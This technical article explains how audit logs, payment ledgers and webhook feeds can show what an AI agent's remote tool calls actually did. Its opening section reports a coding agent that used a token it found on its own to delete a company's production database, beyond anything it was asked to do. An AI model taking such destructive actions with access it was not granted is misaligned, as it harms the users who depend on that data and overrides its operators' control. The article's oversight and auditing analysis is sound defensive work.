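# Provider audit logs and event feeds as evidence of what an AI agent's remote calls did

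## Why a tool's code does not show what its remote call does

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by choosing and making tool calls. A tool is software with a name, a description and a set of inputs, and a tool call is one request the agent makes through it. Some tools act on the user's own computer, for example by opening a file. Many send the request over the network to a service run by another organisation, the provider, such as a hosting company, a payment processor or an email service. The provider's machines then process the request under the provider's rules. The effect of a call is the change, disclosure, message or payment it actually caused.

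People who run agents give each tool a consequence label so that they know what kind of effect to expect before the agent makes the call. The label is "read-only" if the tool changes nothing at the provider, "reversible" if the user can undo the change with an operation the provider offers, such as restoring a file from a trash folder, and "irreversible" if the user can't. A separate mark, "outward", goes on any tool whose effect reaches another party. For example, a user can easily stop sharing a document with a client, but the client may have already read it, and the label "reversible" alone would not show that.

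The program around the agent can use the label to decide which calls need a person's approval. Typically, read-only calls run unattended, irreversible or outward calls wait for approval, and reversible changes go either way, depending on how much risk the operator accepts. A wrong label can therefore let a deletion run unattended or make a person approve a harmless lookup.

The code for a remote call contains little more than the request and the handling of the reply. Reading a tool's code is the natural way to set the label, but it is much more informative for a tool that works on local files.

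### One delete request at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its production database (the live one its customers depend on) to a single request from a coding agent. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the side of Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

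Both print the same command, a web request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs operate the service. The request contains an access token, the operation name volumeDelete and the identifier of one volume, a disk that holds a hosted service's data. By Crane's account, the agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment, the company's test copy of its system. It hit a credential mismatch, searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and sent the request. Nine seconds later the volume was gone, along with the backups that Railway stored with it. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from records held by other providers: Stripe payment histories, calendar entries and email confirmations. On 27 April he announced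 that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduced his message.

Crane is the only source for much of what happened before the request, including the staging task, the mismatch and the token's original purpose, which was to manage web domains. Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database, but a hosting company can see requests, not the task behind them. The first press report, Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), drew on Crane's post and adds no independent confirmation. When Crane asked the agent for its reasons, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane published this answer and treats it as a confession, but it is weak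 evidence of what led to the call, because a language model produced it after the event in answer to a pointed question.

The two men also disagree about Railway. Crane wrote that the backups were deleted with the volume and that every token gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, that this one had account-wide scope, and that a cascading delete had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard while Railway kept separate "disaster backups" off-site. The table compares the facts relevant to the consequence label with what someone reading the request could have learned.

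| Fact about the call | In the request? | Where the knowledge lay |
|---|---|---|
| It deletes one volume | Yes | Crane and Abdelwahab print the same command |
| The token covers the whole account | No, only the token itself | Railway, as Abdelwahab reports |
| The volume holds production data | No, the identifier is an arbitrary string | PocketOS and Railway |
| Deletion is immediate | No | Railway's software and its documentation |
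| Backups disappear with the volume | No | Railway's documentation, as Crane quotes it; Abdelwahab describes a cascading delete |
| Off-site copies allow a recovery | No | Railway; Crane still had no answer after 30 hours |

Some of this was public before the incident. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the call would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". On 13 April, another customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* after deleting the wrong volume through the same operation. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery window in the documentation applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

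After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed the API to match the dashboard. Every deletion now waits 48 hours, during which the user can cancel it. The operation kept its name, and a volumeDelete tool correctly labelled "irreversible change" in March was mislabelled by May even though the tool itself had not changed.

### Annotations that nobody verifies

Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which a server program offers tools and a host, the application the user works in, runs the model and forwards its calls. Since March 2025 the author of a server has been able to attach four true-or-false annotations to each tool. In a Model Context Protocol (2026) post the standard's maintainers explain them as follows:

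- readOnlyHint is true if the tool does not modify its environment. If the author leaves it out, hosts are to assume false.
- destructiveHint applies only to tools that do modify something, and separates destructive changes from merely additive ones. The default is true.
- idempotentHint is true if a second call with the same arguments is safe. The default is false.
- openWorldHint is true if the tool deals with an open world of outside entities and not a closed domain. The default is true.

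Taken together the defaults are pessimistic: a tool without annotations counts as a possibly destructive one that reaches outsiders.

Even when all four values are correct, they do not determine which of the three consequence classes a call belongs to. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, equates destructiveHint with irreversible action, but the maintainers use it to distinguish destroying from adding. Sending an email only adds a message, yet the sender cannot take it back. A user who deletes a Railway volume destroys data but currently has two days to undo the deletion. The open-world annotation is similar to the "outward" mark but not equivalent, since a web search reaches the outside world without changing anything there.

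The protocol also doesn't check whether a tool's annotations are true. As the maintainers point out, a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete files with it. Hosts must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a host could use a flag that it could not trust. The reviewers settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each host decide how much weight to give it.

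Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, tried to measure how much information the hints carry in practice. They took a full snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026, which listed 18,688 distinct servers. They excluded about half because these had no remote address and would have had to run locally. They then requested a list of tools from each of the other 9,234 servers, without calling any tool. Of these servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool and 4,318 failed to connect. The final count was 98,291 tools. The census covers only public servers that were reachable that summer, and private or locally installed ones may differ.

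A single publisher, pipeworx-io, supplied 44,227 of the tools (45.0%), all with the four fields filled in. This inflates the overall adoption rate: 74.0% of all tools carry at least one annotation, compared with 52.8% of other publishers' tools. The most common combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent, open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% of other publishers' tools, which suggests that pipeworx-io used a template rather than assessing each tool separately.

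The most relevant field for consequence labels is destructiveHint. Tool authors set it on 65.8% of tools, but most of those tools are also marked read-only, which makes the field meaningless. Only 12.9% of tools have a value that applies, and 3.1% are marked as destructive. Excluding the big publisher barely changes these shares (11.7% and 3.2%).

The 3.1% understates the share of tools that are destructive. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of servers from the same registry. In 40 repositories that they listed in full, they judged 319 of 1,519 tools destructive, about a fifth. Their sample is small, and their definition of destructive is wider than MCP's because it includes sending messages, moving money and running arbitrary commands. Still, the gap is large, and missing annotations explain a good part of it. They estimate that 70%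 of destructive tools (95% interval 43 to 88%) have neither a destructive annotation nor any confirmation step of their own.

### What host programs do with the hints

Yao and colleagues also used AI coding agents to trace an ordinary MCP tool call through the code of 41 popular open-source hosts with default settings. Of these, 25 were finished applications and 16 were kits for building agents. A second agent from another vendor repeated the trace for 20 hosts and reached the same outcome every time. Thirty-two hosts had no approval step, and seven asked the user before ordinary calls. Qwen Code left the decision to a language-model classifier. OpenAI's Codex CLI decided from the tool's annotations, skipping the prompt if the tool was marked either read-only and non-destructive, or non-destructive and closed-world.

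On the 39 hosts other than those two, a destructive annotation changed nothing, because the hosts that prompt the user would have done so anyway and the rest ignored it. A read-only annotation has somewhat more effect, because VS Code, one of the seven, skips its prompt for tools that carry it. The researchers checked their reading of the code by connecting seven hosts to a dummy server with a tool that deletes notes. When the annotation was the server's only safeguard, opencode and four agent kits deleted the note without prompting the user.

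The researchers paired 269 destructive tools with the 25 applications and weighted the results for how they had sampled the tools. They found that 60.7% of the pairs involve no enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, which they could judge only from documentation, lowers this to 47.5%. These are shares of possible combinations, not of users or calls, and operators can turn approval on.

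If every host asked for approval before running any tool not annotated read-only or non-destructive, the unapproved share would drop from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remainder would be destructive tools wrongly labelled as safe. Counting destructive tools that the study's automatic filter missed, it would be at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. Wrong labels would also cause needless interruptions. Among tools that the filter wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which an application interrupts the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Better labels could reduce those interruptions without letting more deletions through.

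### Comparing the description with the code

One way to check a tool is to compare its description with its code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. For each tool, a program called DCIChecker collected the name, inputs and description that the agent's model receives. It also collected the function behind the tool, the helper functions it calls up to three levels down, and a list of sensitive operations such as network requests, with their arguments where it could work them out. A language model then compared the description and code twice, first with a prompt to confirm that they agree and then with a prompt to find a disagreement. Where the two verdicts differed, a further prompt had the model weigh the reasons on each side. Using both prompts matters because the first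 missed more than half of the real mismatches in a hand-checked sample, and the second raised many false alarms.

The program flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the total and 11.20% of the 17,030 that had a description to compare. They were on 775 servers, 35% of those studied. About three quarters of the cases involved a mismatch in function, and most often the description overstated what the code could do. The remaining 24.8% had side effects that the description left out. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on a currency exchange, but its code placed the order directly.

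To test the program, the researchers inspected 200 flagged and 200 unflagged pairs by hand and found 8 false alarms and 5 misses. They report a recall of 97.46%, but that figure applies to a sample split evenly between the two groups. In the full collection, unflagged pairs outnumber flagged ones about eight to one. If 5 in 200 of those unflagged pairs are also misses, the program missed some 380 mismatches, its recall is nearer 83%, and the true rate of inconsistency is about 13% of described tools. Five misses are a weak basis for this estimate, but with so few false alarms, the correction can only raise the rate above the flagged share.

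Checks like this one catch a class of wrong labels that matters, the PDF uploader among them. Suppose, though, that the checker never erred. For a remote tool, the chain of functions it follows ends in a line that sends a request, and the program that answers the request is not in the repository. Write r for the request, P for the provider's software at that moment and s for the data and settings the provider holds. The effect is then

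e = P(r, s).

A tool's code shows what request r the tool sends for any given inputs, but not the provider's program P that handles the request or the provider's state s when it arrives. The provider can also change P at any time without telling the people who wrote tools for it.

The community-written tool on Glama's *volume_delete* page wraps the same Railway operation that the PocketOS agent called, though that agent sent its request directly and did not use this tool. The code takes a volume identifier, sends the volumeDelete request, receives true or false, and on true prints that the deletion succeeded. The description reads "Delete a volume from a service", which matches the code, so a consistency checker would find no mismatch. Yet the tool's deletions were irreversible until late April 2026 and have been reversible since, because Railway changed how it handles the request. The description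 also advises users to back up the volume first with a companion tool. If Crane's quotation from Railway's documentation is right, a backup stored with the volume would have been deleted with it.

The state s can also change the class. According to Railway's support bot, volumes that still hold data go through the 48-hour window, which leaves open what happens to empty ones. Even careful readers of code make mistakes here. In the approval study, two people rechecked a sample of the labels and disagreed with the language models on whether a tool was destructive in 5 of the 56 cases they felt sure about. In all five, the models had labeled a tool destructive when the people judged it reversible or harmless.

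Looking at the reply does not help much either, even when the caller also checks the result. After Railway's change, a customer, meirelon, reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the API returned true but the volume was still there. He tried again by several routes, listed the volumes after each attempt, and wrongly concluded that the deletions had not worked. The volume was in its 48-hour queue, where it stays visible, and Railway had emailed him a link to cancel the deletion. Another customer was confused in the same way in August, in the thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026).

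Trofimov and Novikov make the general point that an operation the caller sees as a single step is, on the provider's side, a workflow of unknown depth. Their model of the histories of such operations therefore separates events in the world from what the calling program has observed of them. Information from Railway's side ended the confusion over the undeletable volume. Providers commonly keep such information in audit logs, transaction histories and event feeds.

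## What audit logs, transaction histories and event feeds record

Audit logs, transaction histories and event feeds have different triggers. A provider adds an entry to an audit log when someone requests an operation, and the entry records who made the request, what they requested, when, and the result. A transaction history records completed business events, such as charges, refunds, orders or sent messages. An event feed is a stream of notices that a provider sends or publishes when something changes. Many event feeds use webhooks, in which the provider sends each notice as a web request to an address the customer has registered.

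A single tool call can produce all three. If an agent refunds a customer, the payment processor can log the request, enter the refund in its ledger and send a notice that the charge has changed. If the processor refuses the refund, the logged request is usually the only record. If the customer disputes the charge with their bank a month later, the ledger changes without a request from the merchant.

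### One CloudTrail record, field by field

CloudTrail is the audit log of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and GitHub keep audit logs of their own. AWS's *CloudTrail log file examples* include the full record of a command in which a user called Nikki stops two virtual servers, or instances. These are its main fields:

| Field | Content |
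|---|---|
| userIdentity | User Nikki, with her account number, access key identifier and session details |
| eventTime | 19 July 2023, 21:14:20 UTC |
| eventSource and eventName | EC2 (the virtual server service), StopInstances |
| sourceIPAddress and userAgent | 192.0.2.0, AWS command-line program 2.13.5 |
| readOnly | false |
| requestParameters | Two instance identifiers, and "force" set to false |
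| responseElements | For each instance: previous state "running", current state "stopping" |
| errorCode | Absent |
| requestID and eventID | Two long unique identifiers |
| eventCategory | Management |

The identity field shows whose credentials came with the request, but not who was using them. If an agent had sent the command with Nikki's access key, the field would be the same. In a case like the PocketOS deletion, where the agent used a token it had found, an audit log can only point to the token's owner. The source address and the user agent may help narrow down who sent the request, although the calling program can set its user agent to anything.

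The event name is the operation that AWS received, whatever the tool's name or description. If a tool described as pausing a server actually sent TerminateInstances, which deletes it, the event name would still be TerminateInstances. The request parameters identify the target, here with the two instance identifiers, which an agent may fill in only when it makes the call. As with PocketOS's volume, an observer needs some other list to know whether those instances belong to the live system.

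The readOnly flag is AWS's classification of the operation. It is true for DescribeTrails, which lists settings, and false for DeleteTrail. It is the closest field to a consequence label, but it has only two values, and an observer should test it before relying on it. Because it describes the operation and not the outcome, it is false even when a change fails.

The best evidence of an effect is in the response elements. In Nikki's record, they show each server going from "running" to "stopping". AWS had accepted the request and begun to act on it, but the record doesn't establish that either server stopped. The event time is when AWS finished handling the request, so it doesn't establish this either. An observer has to look up the servers' state later to confirm that they stopped. Railway's delayed volume deletions need the same check.

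Other operations finish before AWS replies. When someone creates a user account for a colleague, the response elements contain the new user's identifier and creation date, which AWS could hardly return if the user did not exist. How much the response elements prove therefore depends on the operation, and someone has to check this once for each operation the agent uses.

Empty response elements are harder to interpret. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, the field is null for read-only operations and for changes that return nothing. In the sample records, it is null both when Paulo successfully adds a colleague to the Admin group and when Terry tries to update a trail (the setting that tells CloudTrail where to deliver its records) that doesn't exist. The error code TrailNotFoundException in Terry's record shows that the update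 failed, while Paulo's record has no error code. A missing error code doesn't always mean that a call succeeded, though, because some services put their errors inside the response elements.

A refused call should count as an attempt, not as a sign that the operation is harmless. Terry's UpdateTrail call changed nothing only because he gave the wrong trail name.

The service that receives a call generates the request identifier. In Nikki's record, the same value also appears in the response elements, so a caller who keeps the response can search the logs for it. CloudTrail generates a unique event identifier for each record. In AWS's example, Bob encrypts data with a key that belongs to Alice's account, and CloudTrail sends each of them a record with a different event identifier but the same sharedEventID. Anyone who collects both accounts' logs and counts event identifiers would count this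 action twice. The pair of records also shows that a call reached an account other than the caller's, but that account may belong to the same company, since many companies have several.

CloudTrail sometimes corrects a record by delivering a later one with an addendum field. The addendum fills in or corrects a value in the original, gives the original's identifiers and lists the updated fields. It can also explain that an event arrived late because of a delivery delay or a service outage. A program that reads each record once and doesn't check for later corrections will not have the corrected value.

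By default, CloudTrail leaves out request parameters and response elements larger than 100 KB, and AWS removes secrets. When Arnav creates a key pair, the record contains the key's name and fingerprint but a placeholder for the key itself. CloudTrail also has no general field for the value a setting had before a change. Nikki's record includes the previous state only because the stop operation returns it. Terry's failed request lists the setting he wanted but not the one in force. Anyone who wants to reverse a change whose record lacks the old value must get that value from an earlier record or a backup.

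### Control-plane and data-plane events

Cloud providers distinguish control-plane operations, which manage resources, from data-plane operations, which act on the data inside those resources. Creating a network or attaching a permission policy is a control-plane operation. Reading, uploading or deleting a file in a storage bucket, changing a row in a database table, and running a function are data-plane operations. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* calls the corresponding records management events and data events. Management events also include a few actions that are not API calls, such as a user signing in.

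CloudTrail logs management events by default, but customers have to select data events and pay for them. Whether a call counts as a management event or a data event has little to do with how much harm it can cause. Deleting a storage bucket produces a management event, but an agent that deletes ten thousand customer files one at a time and leaves the empty bucket in place produces only data events. An observer who reads the default log would see none of those deletions and might conclude that the tool only reads data.

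In AWS's sample data event, a user publishes a message to a topic through AWS's notification service, which forwards it to everyone subscribed to that topic. CloudTrail records a message identifier in the response elements, but replaces the message's text, subject and attributes with a note that they are hidden for security reasons. The record therefore shows that AWS accepted a message for a particular topic, but not what the message disclosed or who received it. The subscribers could be customers or the company's own programs, so someone has to check the subscriber list to decide whether to mark the tool "outward".

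A control-plane call can also cause data-plane effects much later. S3, Amazon's file storage service, lets customers set lifecycle rules that delete files once they reach a certain age. An agent can set such a rule with one request, and the deletions follow over weeks without another. According to the edition of AWS's guide for its Chinese regions, CloudTrail will deliver S3 lifecycle events from 21 December 2026 to trails that already log S3 data events. Until then, that activity appears only in S3's own access logs.

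The list of data events keeps growing. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*, in the edition for its European cloud, includes a type for agents that use MCP tools in WorkSpaces Applications, a service that runs desktop programs remotely. AWS can therefore record tool calls in that service as a separate category, but on most services an agent's call looks like any other request.

CloudTrail's log files do not list events in any particular order, and a file can contain records from any time before its delivery. To reconstruct a sequence, an observer has to sort by event time, which in AWS's samples is precise only to the second. AWS's *Logging data events* says that everything a trail logs is also available in EventBridge, a service that passes events to other programs. An observer can therefore read the audit log as an event feed, but each record still describes a request and the service's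 immediate reply.

### A card charge and its refund

For a tool that moves money, the provider's ledger is usually better evidence than its log of requests. For example, suppose an agent uses Stripe, a payment processor, to charge a customer's card $10.99, the amount in the sample that accompanies Stripe's *The Charge object*.

When an agent's tool sends a request to Stripe's API, Stripe gives the request an identifier. Merchants can read the request log in Stripe's dashboard but not through the API, according to Stripe's *The Event object*. A program that automatically checks what a request did therefore has to work from the objects the request created or changed.

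The first is the charge. It contains the amount in cents (1099), a status that is "succeeded", "pending" or "failed", and the amounts captured and refunded so far. Its "paid" field is easy to misread because it is true if the charge succeeded, but also if the card issuer has only authorised it for later capture. An authorisation reserves the money without collecting it, as hotels do with a deposit. In the sample, "captured" is true and the captured amount is 1099, so the full amount was collected.

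The charge also contains the identifier of a balance transaction, Stripe's term for a ledger entry. Stripe's *The Balance Transaction object* gives each entry a gross amount, a fee and a net amount, where

net = amount − fee.

If the fee were 60 cents, this sale would add 1039 cents to the merchant's balance. The entry's status is "pending" until the merchant can use the money and "available" afterwards. The "source" field contains the identifier of the object the entry relates to, here the charge.

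Now suppose the agent refunds the customer. Stripe creates a refund and adds a second ledger entry with a negative amount. The original entry remains, and the charge still points to it. On the charge, the refunded amount rises from 0 to 1099 and the field "refunded" becomes true. If the agent had returned only $5, "refunded" would still be false, so a program that checks only that field would miss a partial refund.

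Stripe's *Balance transaction types* explains what creates each kind of entry. The table applies those rules to a $10.99 payment, with amounts in cents and before fees.

| What happened | Ledger entries |
|---|---|
| A card charge succeeds | charge +1099 |
| The merchant refunds it in full | charge +1099, refund −1099 |
| The customer's bank cannot process the refund | charge +1099, refund −1099, refund_failure +1099 |
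| The merchant authorises $10.99 and captures $8.00 | charge +1099, refund −299 |
| The customer disputes the charge | charge +1099, adjustment −1099 |
| The merchant wins the dispute | charge +1099, adjustment −1099, adjustment +1099 |
| A direct debit fails while pending | payment +1099, payment_failure_refund −1099 |

A logged request shows only that someone asked for a charge. Stripe creates a "charge" entry when a card charge succeeds, so the entry is evidence that the payment went through. Stripe also recommends using this record to report on a merchant's balance. An error in it would misstate how much money the merchant has, so Stripe and the merchant both have a reason to notice and correct it. Few people have a similar reason to check a request log.

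A ledger entry can appear before the refund or payment it records has succeeded. Stripe creates a refund entry when it starts the refund, before the customer's bank has accepted it. If the refund fails, for example because the customer's account is closed, the money returns to the merchant. Stripe lists such failures both under their own type and as "adjustment", so a program should look for either. The first entry for a direct debit also appears while the payment can still fail. Its status is "pending", but a successful card payment also has an entry marked "pending" until the merchant can use the money. The status of the charge is a better guide to whether the payment succeeded.

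The partial capture can also mislead because it produces an entry of type "refund" although nobody refunded anything. An observer who read only the ledger might conclude that a tool for capturing payments also issues refunds, and mislabel it. Looking up the charge, which lists captured and refunded amounts separately, would help prevent this mistake.

A customer starts a dispute through their bank. The merchant sends no request, so the merchant's request log doesn't record it. The charge's "disputed" field becomes true, but it doesn't show the amount or the outcome. The ledger shows both, because Stripe deducts the disputed amount in one adjustment and returns it in another if the merchant wins. Each entry lists the dispute as its source. A merchant who checked the agent's charge that day and never went back to the ledger would record a completed sale, even though Stripe later deducted the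 money.

A balance transaction in the ledger shows that the merchant's balance changed and links to the charge or refund responsible, but it has no field for the person or program that made the request. Determining whether an agent was behind the charge requires other records.

### From a change to a webhook

When the charge changes, Stripe can also create an event, in this case of type charge.refunded. The event has its own identifier and creation time, and it contains a copy of the charge as it was at that moment. If an API request caused the change, the event also includes that request's identifier. If the field is empty, the change was automatic, such as the regular renewal of a subscription. The request identifier is valuable for studying an agent's effects because it connects an outcome to a request, which neither the ledger entry nor the charge does.

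Stripe never changes the data in an event after creating it. If the agent refunds $3 and a staff member later refunds the remaining $7.99, the charge will show a total of 1099 cents refunded. The first event will still contain a copy of the charge showing 300 cents refunded, and the second a copy showing 1099, so stored events preserve a history that the current charge object doesn't.

Only some Stripe events include values from before the change. Those whose type ends in "updated" list the changed attributes with their previous values. A charge.refunded event has no such list, so an observer has to compare the event's copy of the charge with an earlier one. Stripe also offers "thin" events, which identify the object without including a copy. The receiver then fetches the latest version. If the charge has changed twice by then, the receiver won't see the state in between.

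Stripe delivers the event as a web request to the address that the merchant registered. Anyone who learns the address could send a forged notice to it, so Stripe signs every delivery. The signature is

s = HMAC-SHA256(k, t + "." + body),

where k is a secret shared between Stripe and the receiver, t is the time of sending and body is the exact text of the notice. HMAC-SHA256 is a keyed checksum: without k, nobody can compute the right value for a text of their own. The receiver computes s from the text that arrived and compares the result with the signature in the request's header. The text has to be the original one. Many web frameworks reformat it before the program sees it, and even a changed space makes the comparison fail.

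An attacker could also record a genuine delivery and send it again. Stripe's software libraries therefore reject a notice if t is more than five minutes from the current time. Stripe makes a new timestamp and signature for each attempt, so a legitimate delivery that succeeds after two days still passes. Setting the limit to zero turns this check off. The header may also contain extra entries for debugging. Stripe's *Manage webhook endpoints* warns against using these for verification, because they are unsigned and an attacker can make up values that match a forged notice.

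A valid signature shows that Stripe sent the notice and that nobody altered it on the way, so the notice is as reliable as an object the receiver fetches directly from Stripe. The signature does not identify who caused the change the notice reports.

### Duplicates, disorder and missing events

The receiver confirms a delivery by returning a success code, and should do so before any lengthy processing. Stripe treats any other response as a failure, including a redirect or a late reply. In live mode, it then retries for up to three days at increasing intervals.

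Retries make duplicates unavoidable. If the receiver processes a notice but its confirmation gets lost, Stripe can't tell that the notice arrived, so it sends the notice again. The repeat has the same event identifier, so it is easy to recognise. Occasionally Stripe creates two separate events for one change, with different identifiers. Stripe suggests identifying these duplicates by comparing the event type and the identifier of the object inside each event.

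Two partial refunds of the same charge produce two events with the same type and charge identifier, just as a duplicated event does. A program that discarded the second event would miss a real refund. Comparing the refunded amounts in the two events should distinguish the cases, because the amount is higher after a second refund but unchanged in a duplicate.

Events can also arrive in the wrong order. Starting a Stripe subscription can produce events for the subscription, the invoice, its payment and the charge, and the payment event may arrive first. Their creation times do not reliably show the order, because Stripe records them in whole seconds and several events can share one. Fourthwall's *Webhook ordering guarantees, delivery constraints, and best practices* similarly warns users of its online shops that notice of an order's update may arrive before notice of its creation. It also says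 delivery isn't guaranteed, and advises anyone who needs consistent data to fetch it periodically.

The following procedure, which follows Stripe's advice, deals with most of these problems:

1. Verify the signature on the original text and reject the notice if it doesn't match.
2. Store the event under its identifier, then return a success code. Storing it first means that a crash immediately afterwards can't lose it.
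3. If the identifier is already in the store, skip the event but still return a success code. Otherwise Stripe will keep retrying.
4. Fetch the current version of the object and use it, instead of the order of arrival, to decide how things stand. Keep the copy from the event as well, since it shows the state at the time.
5. After an outage, ask the provider for its list of events and process the ones that are missing.

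After an outage, a program can request Stripe's list of events starting from the last one that arrived before the outage. With automatic paging, the list returns later events in chronological order, whereas webhooks can arrive out of order. The list goes back 30 days. An optional filter limits it to events that Stripe has failed to deliver to at least one address or is still trying to deliver, which is useful after an ordinary outage. But if the receiver confirmed an event and then lost it, the filter leaves that event out because Stripe counts it as delivered, so a program that has lost its own data needs the complete list.

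Stripe's sample code for this recovery marks each event as "processing" before starting work on it, so that a retry and the recovery program don't handle the same event at once. If the program crashes before finishing, the mark remains, and every later copy looks like a duplicate. If the mark expired after a set time, another attempt could begin.

Even Stripe's list of events can be incomplete, because in rare cases Stripe fails to create an event. It then sends a notice with the type of the missing event and the identifier of the affected object, but the notice is in public preview and a receiver must register for it. An observer can still fetch the object in its current state, but the copy from the time of the change is gone. According to Stripe's *Types of events*, Stripe also creates some types of event only if a webhook listens for them by name, and a webhook set to receive everything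 doesn't count. The absence of an event is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened, unless the observer has checked that Stripe creates that type for the account.

### The three kinds of record compared

To check a refund made by an agent, an investigator would use the audit log to find out who requested it, the transaction history to find out whether the money moved, and the event feed to connect the request to the transaction. The table uses CloudTrail as the example of an audit log and Stripe's records as examples of a transaction history and an event feed.

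| | Audit log (CloudTrail) | Transaction history (Stripe's ledger) | Event feed (Stripe's webhooks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a record | A request, even if it fails; also sign-ins and some events that AWS services generate | A movement of money into, out of or within the merchant's balance, whoever started it | A change to an object, whether a request or an automatic process caused it |
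| Request or outcome | The request and the immediate reply, which may come before the effect is complete | The outcome for the balance, which a later entry can reverse | The outcome, with the identifier of the request if there was one |
| Ordering | None in the log files; each record has a time | Each entry has a creation time in whole seconds | No guarantee on delivery; the list of past events can be read in chronological order |
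| Before-and-after values | New values in the request; old values only if the operation returns them | The amount of each change, without the balance before or after | A copy of the object after the change, except in thin events; previous values only in "updated" events |

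## Matching provider records to the tool call that caused them

To learn what one tool call did, an observer has to separate the records it caused from the account's other records. The data from the tool's side includes the request, usually the reply, and the time of each. A matching key is a value that appears in both this data and the provider's records. Some keys identify a single request, while others match any change made around the time of the call. A weak key can lead to a false match, in which the observer attributes a record to a call that did not cause it and may then give the tool the wrong consequence label.

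### Matching keys, from strongest to weakest

The best way to match a provider's record to a tool call is by the request identifier that the provider returns with its reply. AWS returns two, x-amz-request-id and x-amz-id-2, and includes both in the CloudTrail record. Both are in the reply's headers, so a tool that keeps only the body loses them. This method also fails if the connection drops before the reply arrives, or if the record has no identifier, which can happen because AWS lists CloudTrail's requestID field as optional.

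If the reply to a request is lost, the caller can still use an idempotency key to find the event that the request caused. The caller generates this value and sends it with the request so that the provider can recognise a repeat and avoid carrying it out twice. Since 23 May 2017, Stripe has included the key in the event that the request triggers. About two weeks before that, Remi J. suggested a workaround for lost replies in *idempotency key with webhooks*, a discussion thread about Stripe. The caller sends the request again with the same key, Stripe returns the original response, and the caller learns which object to look for in the events. In the same thread, Robin (2017) wanted notices to show whether a change came from the API, the dashboard or an automatic process.

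The provider has to support idempotency keys for the operation, and the tool has to save each key before sending it. If the tool's code retries after a timeout, it can reuse the saved key. But if the agent sees the timeout and calls the tool again, the code may generate a new key, and the provider will treat the second request as new. The customer could then pay twice, and each payment would have its own correctly matched record.

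A caller can also attach a tag to the object it creates or changes. The tag stays on the object after the call, so if a colleague later edits the object, the record of that edit may contain the agent's tag too. On AWS, resource tags appear only in event data stores, a type of searchable log storage, and only if the customer has configured the stores to include them. Records about deleted resources don't include tags, which makes tags a poor way to match deletions to calls.

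If no value identifies the request, a credential that only one agent uses can narrow the search. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, when a program assumes a role, AWS issues temporary credentials, and the records of calls made with them include a session name set when the session began. An operator who starts a new session for each task, named with the task number, can find all of that task's records. Administrators can also require a source identity, which identifies the original user even when one role assumes another. Operators have to set up both before the agent runs.

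A credential doesn't distinguish between calls in the same session, so if an agent deletes five files, the observer needs another field to match on to tell the deletions apart. Matching by credential also fails if someone else uses the agent's credential, or if the agent uses a different one, as the PocketOS agent did with the token it found.

The weakest key is a resource's name plus a time window. It requires only a record of what the call targeted and when it ran. The window has to allow for clock differences and slow operations, because AWS's event time is when the request finished, according to the clock of the machine that handled it. If the call was meant to create something and the reply was lost, the caller may not know the new resource's name. Other details of the request can help, such as an email's recipient and a hash of its attachment (a short fingerprint that changes if the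 file changes).

### The chance of a false match

Suppose other people and programs make λ writes a minute on the account, at independent times and a steady average rate. The number of unrelated writes in a window of w minutes then follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = λw. The chance of none is e^(−λw), so the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−λw).

At 0.2 writes a minute and a 5-minute window, m is 1 and the chance is 63%. The table lists the chance for other rates and windows.

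| Writes by others | 30-second window | 1-minute window | 5-minute window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 a minute | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.2 a minute | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 2 a minute | 63% | 86% | over 99.9% |

Filtering by resource lowers λ to the rate of other writes that touch the same resource. If one in twenty of the other writes does, λ falls from 0.2 to 0.01 and the chance over 5 minutes falls from 63% to about 5%.

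Assuming independent times is optimistic because people often work on the same things as their agents, and someone who sees an agent change the wrong file may change it back within a minute. Estimating λ from the minutes around the agent's earlier calls is therefore safer than using a daily average.

An unrelated write in the window does not always cause a false match. If the agent's own record is also in the window and a program picks a candidate at random, it picks correctly with probability (1 − e^(−m))/m, so for m = 1 it is wrong 37% of the time. A program that accepted a match only when there was exactly one candidate would leave 63% of these calls unmatched for m = 1, but it would never choose the wrong record while the right one was present.

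The careful program can still make a mistake when the agent's record is missing and a single unrelated write is in the window. If c is the coverage, the probability that the provider records the agent's change where the observer can read it, the share of accepted matches that are false is

(1 − c)m / (c + (1 − c)m).

With c = 0.9 and m = 1, one in ten accepted matches is false, even though each looked unambiguous. A narrower window or a stricter filter reduces m and therefore the share of false matches.

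### One call with many records

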